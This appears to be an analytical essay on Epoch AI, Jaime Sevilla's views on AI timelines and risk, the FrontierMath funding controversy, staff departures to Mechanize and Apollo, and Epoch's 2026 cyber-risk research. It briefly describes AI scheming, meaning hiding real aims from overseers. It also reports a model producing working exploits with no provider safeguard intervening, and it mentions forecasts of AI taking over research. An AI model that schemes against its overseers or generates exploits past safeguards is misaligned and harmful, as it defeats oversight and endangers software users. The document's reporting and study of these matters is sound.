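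The illustration supports the commenter, at least on the facts. To be worthwhile for an elderly relative, a five-year delay must reduce risk by about 45 times as much as it must for a young adult. Bostrom suggests that concern for relatives may roughly cancel out across a population, because people love both their grandparents and their grandchildren. It needn't cancel out for any one person, and the relatives Sevilla mentioned were older. Still, the objection applies most strongly to someone who decides how fast AI develops, and Sevilla had said the decision shouldn't be his alone.

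Another critic argued that if Sevilla cared about his family, preventing superintelligence for at least a few years should be a far bigger priority for him than getting its benefits early. That follows if the risk is high and a few years' delay would reduce it a lot, for example from 50% to 25%, but not if the delay would reduce it by only one percentage point. Sevilla and the critic agree that his family's lives matter but disagree about how likely AI is to kill them.

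The defender thought Sevilla had expressed a common person-affecting view in unusually personal terms. On this view, what matters is how our actions affect particular people, usually those alive now, and not how many future people come to exist. Sevilla said that everyone he knows would be dead after a century's wait, and the same is true of nearly everyone else alive today. The defender thought Sevilla would have faced much less anger if he had just said he wasn't a longtermist. The defender also noted that many people who want to slow AI down are thinking of their own families too, and believed that Sevilla had broken no norm, though some of what he said about AI was probably wrong.

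A critic who had read more of the thread disagreed, because Sevilla kept returning to himself and his actual friends and family. The critic argued that someone who wants AI to be safe for their children's sake also protects other people's children, while someone who wants it sooner for their parents' sake may be putting those children at risk.

In a separate exchange on the EA Forum, someone asked Sevilla why it should matter morally whether a human or an AI took a person's place after their death. He replied that he didn't want either to replace him, and that he wanted to be there in the future himself, along with any fellow humans who wished to be. That is close to a person-affecting view, and it covers far more people than his friends and family.

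## How concern about AI risk shaped what Epoch studies

When Epoch's founders introduced the organization on the EA Forum in 2022, they argued that grantmakers, policymakers and technical researchers needed to know when and how transformative AI would arrive. They planned to collect data on two decades of machine learning and extrapolate the trends, then use the results in economic and statistical models of how fast AI would advance.

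Epoch had early ties to people who worried about how dangerous AI is, though neither project measures that. Rethink Priorities, a research group with roots in effective altruism, was its fiscal sponsor, lending the new organisation its legal status. Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy was one of two outside advisers. Epoch became an independent nonprofit in early 2025, and Davidson and Ajeya Cotra joined its board. Cotra had written a well-known forecast of transformative AI at Open Philanthropy.

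Fear of doing harm also affected what the founders published. A reader of the announcement worried that Epoch's charts would excite people about building bigger models, and pointed out that The Economist had printed Epoch's work under the heading "The blessings of scale". Someone at Epoch replied that the team had dropped a project or cut information from an article at least three times, for reasons such as not wanting to draw attention to a topic. But the same person thought that the AI safety community had become too secretive, and that companies already had such strong reasons to invest in AI that talk of scaling would hardly influence what they did.

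### How the data enters arguments about risk

Two of Epoch's main subjects are the computing power (compute) developers use to train AI and the rate at which better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result. Multiplying the two growth rates gives the growth of "effective compute", which many forecasters use to estimate when AI will reach a given level.

Suppose, for illustration, that AI able to do most research by itself needs a million times the effective compute of today's best model. If training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows twelvefold a year and reaches that level in about five and a half years. If algorithms become only 1.5 times as efficient each year, it takes nearly eight years, which matters to someone who thinks AI is dangerous because it leaves about two more years to make it safe.

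Algorithmic progress also matters for regulation. The Spanish report that Sevilla signed in 2023 recommended outside audits for the systems trained with the most compute. If regulators set a fixed compute threshold and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, after three years a developer could match a model trained at the threshold with a twenty-seventh of the compute and avoid the audit.

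Sevilla said on LessWrong that two senior people at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had praised Epoch's paper on algorithmic progress because it directly informed their own models. Epoch's impact report for 2025 quotes Luke Muehlhauser, who runs AI governance and policy at the same funder (Epoch AI, 2026). He said that the funder's AI grantmaking depends heavily on when advanced AI will arrive, and that its analysis of this question often took numbers from Epoch.

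People far more alarmed than Sevilla also use Epoch's data. He has said that two well-known forecasts, *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*, rely heavily on Epoch's work, although he disagrees with their perspectives. Both describe AI systems taking over AI research within a few years and quickly becoming far more capable than people. Epoch can measure how fast compute has grown, but it cannot determine from its data how much compute such a system needs or how much faster progress would be once AI did the research. Someone can therefore accept all of Epoch's data and still prefer Sevilla's median date of 2045 for nearly full automation. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote *Situational Awareness*, gave Epoch $200,000 in January 2025 to pilot a new benchmark.

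### Better evidence for everyone

In *What is Epoch?* (2025), an essay he signed as Epoch AI's director, Sevilla argued that people will make better decisions about AI, on average, if they collectively know more about it. He wrote that, by default, a few people close to the technology would hold most of the information, while policymakers, journalists and outside researchers would get a late and limited view. He expected to disagree with some of the decisions that Epoch's data would inform. His argument is consistent with a concern about concentration of power, though he did not make that connection himself.

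One LessWrong reader doubted the theory because Epoch's own staff knew far more about AI than the average reader, yet three of them had just made what this reader considered an incredibly bad decision, presumably founding Mechanize. Sevilla's claim is about averages, so a few bad decisions do not refute it. A bigger difficulty is that people want different things from AI. If investors and regulators learn that a shortage of electricity is holding AI back, an investor can build power stations, while a regulator can use the shortage to slow AI down. Both make better decisions by their own standards, and the effect on risk depends on which of them acts sooner and with more money.

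The essay also explains how Epoch chooses its work. A benchmark has to improve the public's understanding of where AI is heading. Before taking on a client, Sevilla and his colleagues consider whether the project would deepen their understanding of AI, whether the client makes important decisions about it, whether they can publish the results, whether they would learn from the client, and whether the price is fair. They prefer government clients, and charge at least as much as industry consultants do to avoid accidentally subsidising anyone. Epoch AI's *Funders*, a list of grants and clients up to October 2026, adds that Epoch requires full editorial independence.

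Neither list includes whether a project would make a catastrophe more or less likely. Sevilla wrote that Epoch was "decidedly neutral" on whether advancing AI would benefit society, and would take on work that sped AI up or slowed it down as long as the work's main purpose was public understanding. In 2022 the team sometimes held work back because of the attention it might attract. Sevilla did not mention this practice in the essay, though staff may still follow it.

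### Why Epoch said little about risk

In his LessWrong reply a few months before the essay, Sevilla disclosed that Epoch's managers had chosen not to talk about AI risk or work publicly on measuring it. He said the managers disagreed about risk, which made it hard to write from a consensus view, and that talking about it would alienate people sceptical of it. He also said the evidence fell short of the standard at which Epoch felt comfortable writing.

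The disagreement explains why Epoch had no official position, but not why individuals couldn't publish signed articles about risk. The worry about sceptical readers is harder to reconcile with the June essay, in which Sevilla promised to share findings without tailoring them to a narrative. Leaving out a subject because some readers dislike it lets the audience influence the content, even though it isn't misreporting. The third reason is partly circular, because the evidence will probably stay thin if organisations that are good at measurement don't collect it.

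Sevilla described the staff as a mix of very worried and sceptical people, none of them dismissive, and thought the more charismatic and outspoken ones tended to be sceptics, so someone who knew Epoch only from its podcast could think it less worried than it was. Sevilla was replying to a question from a LessWrong user who had just heard an episode about AI replacing workers within 5 to 10 years and objected that nobody had even hinted at the dangers.

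Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, thought this was fine. He expected most listeners to such a specialised podcast to know the arguments about risk already, and said that repeating them in everything would be annoying and preachy. Another reader agreed that not every episode needed to mention risk, but thought that if Epoch never mentioned it, listeners would conclude that well-informed people weren't worried. That concern is reasonable for journalists and officials who come to Epoch for numbers, but weaker for the podcast's regular audience.

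Some people Sevilla dealt with hoped Epoch would first gain influence and then speak out about risk, a strategy he wasn't comfortable with. He told readers that, as Epoch grew, they should expect it to communicate at about the same level, although it might say more if it found more evidence or built better tools. If he had agreed to the plan, sceptics who trusted Epoch would have had good reason to feel deceived later.

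He also denied that funders decided what Epoch wrote. He thought Open Philanthropy paid mainly for evidence for use in its own models, but also valued clear public evidence on policy questions, such as whether AI could rapidly improve its own software. He said that Epoch had complete editorial control and that he had turned down topics suggested by Open Philanthropy staff. But a large funder can still influence research without editing it, by paying for some programmes and not others. The grants that Epoch AI lists from Coefficient Giving since June 2022 total about $47.8 million, including $22.7 million from October 2026.

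### FrontierMath

The controversy over FrontierMath, Epoch's mathematics benchmark, did the most damage to its reputation for neutrality. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved 25.2% of the problems, compared with a previous best of 2%. Epoch did not publicly disclose until then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. The Decoder reported that, according to the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, the more than 60 mathematicians who helped write the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. One commenter on the post called the arrangement an incredibly obvious conflict of interest. In *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’*, Meyer (2025) reported for Fortune that OpenAI's critics had seized on the affair.

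Sevilla and Besiroglu explained the terms of Epoch AI's agreement with OpenAI in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It could see the problems and their solutions, but Epoch was preparing 50 problems whose solutions it would withhold from OpenAI as a further check. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the scores, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

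Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly. Epoch asked before launching the benchmark in November 2024, but OpenAI agreed only shortly before announcing o3. The contract did allow Epoch to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, and Sevilla later said it was a mistake to tell only those who asked. The lack of disclosure mattered to anyone worried about AI risk because a mathematician who did not want to help OpenAI build more capable models never got the chance to refuse.

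Sevilla acknowledged that OpenAI's exclusive access to FrontierMath had reduced confidence in its scores. He promised that Epoch would tell all future contributors who was paying, name the funders when it released a benchmark, keep ownership of new benchmarks and give AI companies equal access to them. OpenAI still commissioned FrontierMath's hardest tier, which Epoch finished in 2025, though Epoch held back 20 of its 50 problems. Epoch now publishes a list of its clients, which includes OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Anthropic and two investment firms. It also discloses that it holds some chip and AI stocks, so that it will have more money if AI booms and its work matters more. This is a sensible hedge, but it gives a neutral organisation a financial interest in an AI boom.

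On LessWrong, Sevilla conceded that the FrontierMath benchmark and a paper on distributed training (spreading the training of one model across several sites) had plausibly sped up AI development. He was willing to accept that in return for better public evidence. A benchmark can help developers see which changes to a model work. Nobody in these debates estimated how much difference FrontierMath made. One of Sevilla's defenders was unsure whether it had been a good idea, and said Sevilla had not been very involved in it.

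### The founders of Mechanize and Apollo

People who left Epoch have started organisations with almost opposite aims. Marius Hobbhahn, one of the seven founders, left to create Apollo Research, a safety organisation that studies scheming, in which an AI system hides its real aims from the people overseeing it. Besiroglu, associate director from the beginning, left with three other employees to create Mechanize, whose stated goal was to automate the whole economy as soon as possible.

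Sevilla treated the two departures alike in his essay. He wrote that Epoch was not a company incubator, but that he was glad to employ people with different beliefs while their work fitted its mission, and then to part ways. He added that Epoch might negotiate a fair price if former staff wanted to make money from work they had done there. Epoch's account on X reposted the Mechanize announcement and wished the founders luck, which some EA Forum readers took as a tacit endorsement.

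One critic on LessWrong accused the Mechanize founders of "burning the commons". The critic argued that forecasters need colleagues with a range of views to correct their biases, and that outsiders need to be able to talk to them freely. The critic thought this diversity and openness would not last if staff used what they learned to profit from speeding up AI, and wanted forecasting groups to hire more carefully. An Epoch employee replied that hiring this way would create an intellectual bubble, and that the safety community would be worse off relying only on forecasts from committed safety advocates.

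The critic compared forecasters to doctors and lawyers, who can't freely use what they learn from clients. Another participant asked whether people who had left OpenAI over safety should use their experience only in ways OpenAI approved of. Few people who worry about AI would accept that restriction, and a rule against using Epoch's knowledge for a cause its management didn't share could also have applied to Apollo. The critic eventually described the misuse as recklessly accelerating AI, which is an objection to what Mechanize does rather than to how its founders left.

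Another critic blamed Epoch's choice of projects. This critic thought Epoch could reasonably hire sceptics, but that its leaders should have avoided harmful work, such as tests of how well AI can operate a computer, and should not have given Besiroglu the power to start it. That objection is harder for Sevilla to answer, because his rules allow an informative project to go ahead even if it helps developers. The Apollo and Mechanize cases suggest that he applied those rules evenly, but the effects could still be lopsided if one of the two organisations changes the course of AI much more than the other.

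### Whether existential risk drives Epoch's choices

Some people thought that Epoch had taken money meant for AI safety under false pretences. It had raised funds on the EA Forum in early 2023 and was still recruiting there in December 2024. One commenter pointed out that the 2023 appeal was meant to cover spending until September 2025, long enough for Epoch's views to change. The commenter argued that Epoch might have an ethical duty to return the remaining money or pass it on to others if donors would not have funded the organisation it became. The commenter also said that donors had arguably received the forecasting work they paid for, and did not accuse Epoch of misleading anyone.

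Others doubted that Epoch had ever been a safety organisation. Its founding announcement supports that view, since Epoch promised forecasts and took no position on how dangerous AI was. The announcement also mentioned Open Philanthropy and effective altruist partners, which helps explain why readers assumed Epoch had a safety mission. Epoch's largest funder, Coefficient Giving, doesn't seem to have felt misled. It made its biggest grant by far in October 2026, a year and a half after the Mechanize dispute. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who funds work on existential risk, gave $600,000 in January 2025, before the dispute.

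Nanda said that Sevilla was sincerely motivated by reducing existential risk, though not by that alone, and that he disagreed with others worried about it mostly on facts, such as which risks were most likely. A critic replied that existential risk was not among Sevilla's main reasons for working at Epoch. The critic thought he valued the work for other reasons and would continue it even if it raised the risk slightly, and added that people should be presumed to lack this motive unless they directly claim it.

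In his LessWrong reply, Sevilla wrote that he had co-founded Epoch "to get evidence and clarity on AI and its risks", and that this was still a large motivation. But wanting to understand a danger doesn't necessarily mean choosing projects because they reduce it. Another participant suggested that Sevilla thought it was good for people to know more about something as important as AI, much as a donor might give cash to the world's poorest people without working out every consequence. That explanation fits the evidence best. Concern about risk helped lead to Epoch's founding and still attracts much of its money, but its published criteria favor projects for the information they provide.

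### Measuring a danger in 2026

Epoch grew quickly after the disputes. It reported raising $10.3 million in 2025 and having 21 full-time staff. Its plans for 2026 covered data, benchmarks and commissioned research, but did not include a programme on catastrophic risk. They did include looking for evidence on whether AI could speed up its own development.

Some of the data bears on Sevilla's own worries. Bogaart and colleagues reported in November 2026 that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Both people worried about concentration of power and a government that wants to keep its lead can use those figures.

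In 2026 Epoch's researchers also began to publish much more about the danger of AI breaking into software. In April Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model could find and exploit security flaws by itself. Epoch AI (2026) then counted the serious flaws that notable organisations published each month. There were about 1,550 in June, more than three times the monthly record before the announcement. The rise is ambiguous, because defenders were using AI to find and fix flaws.

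Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares the best models anyone can download with those companies keep under their control. If downloadable models stay that far behind, a company that restricts a dangerous model gives everyone else about half a year to prepare.

The Firefox experiment was a more direct test of harm, in which a freely available model turned published security fixes into working attacks. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) added in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, a summary dated 30 October, that no provider's safeguards had intervened. The team reported a previously unknown flaw to Mozilla, Firefox's maker, which fixed it before the summary came out. They also urged software developers to deliver fixes faster and keep them private until release.

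Here Epoch is publicly measuring a risk, which its managers had chosen not to do in early 2025. The change is smaller than it looks, because Epoch had already tracked AI models for biology in 2024 and 2025 with money from Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. The Firefox result also avoids the problems Sevilla had described. Staff who disagree about AI takeover can agree on whether an attack worked, and a sceptic can check the evidence. He had said Epoch might discuss risk more if it had better evidence or tools, and a controlled experiment provides both.

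Ament and colleagues expected the problem to get worse as open models improved, but made no claim about whether such models would help attackers more than defenders overall. They gave advice to software developers but took no position on AI policy, and Epoch still declines to take one. Sevilla is not one of the three lead authors, and there is no sign that he prompted the work or that Epoch announced a new policy on risk.
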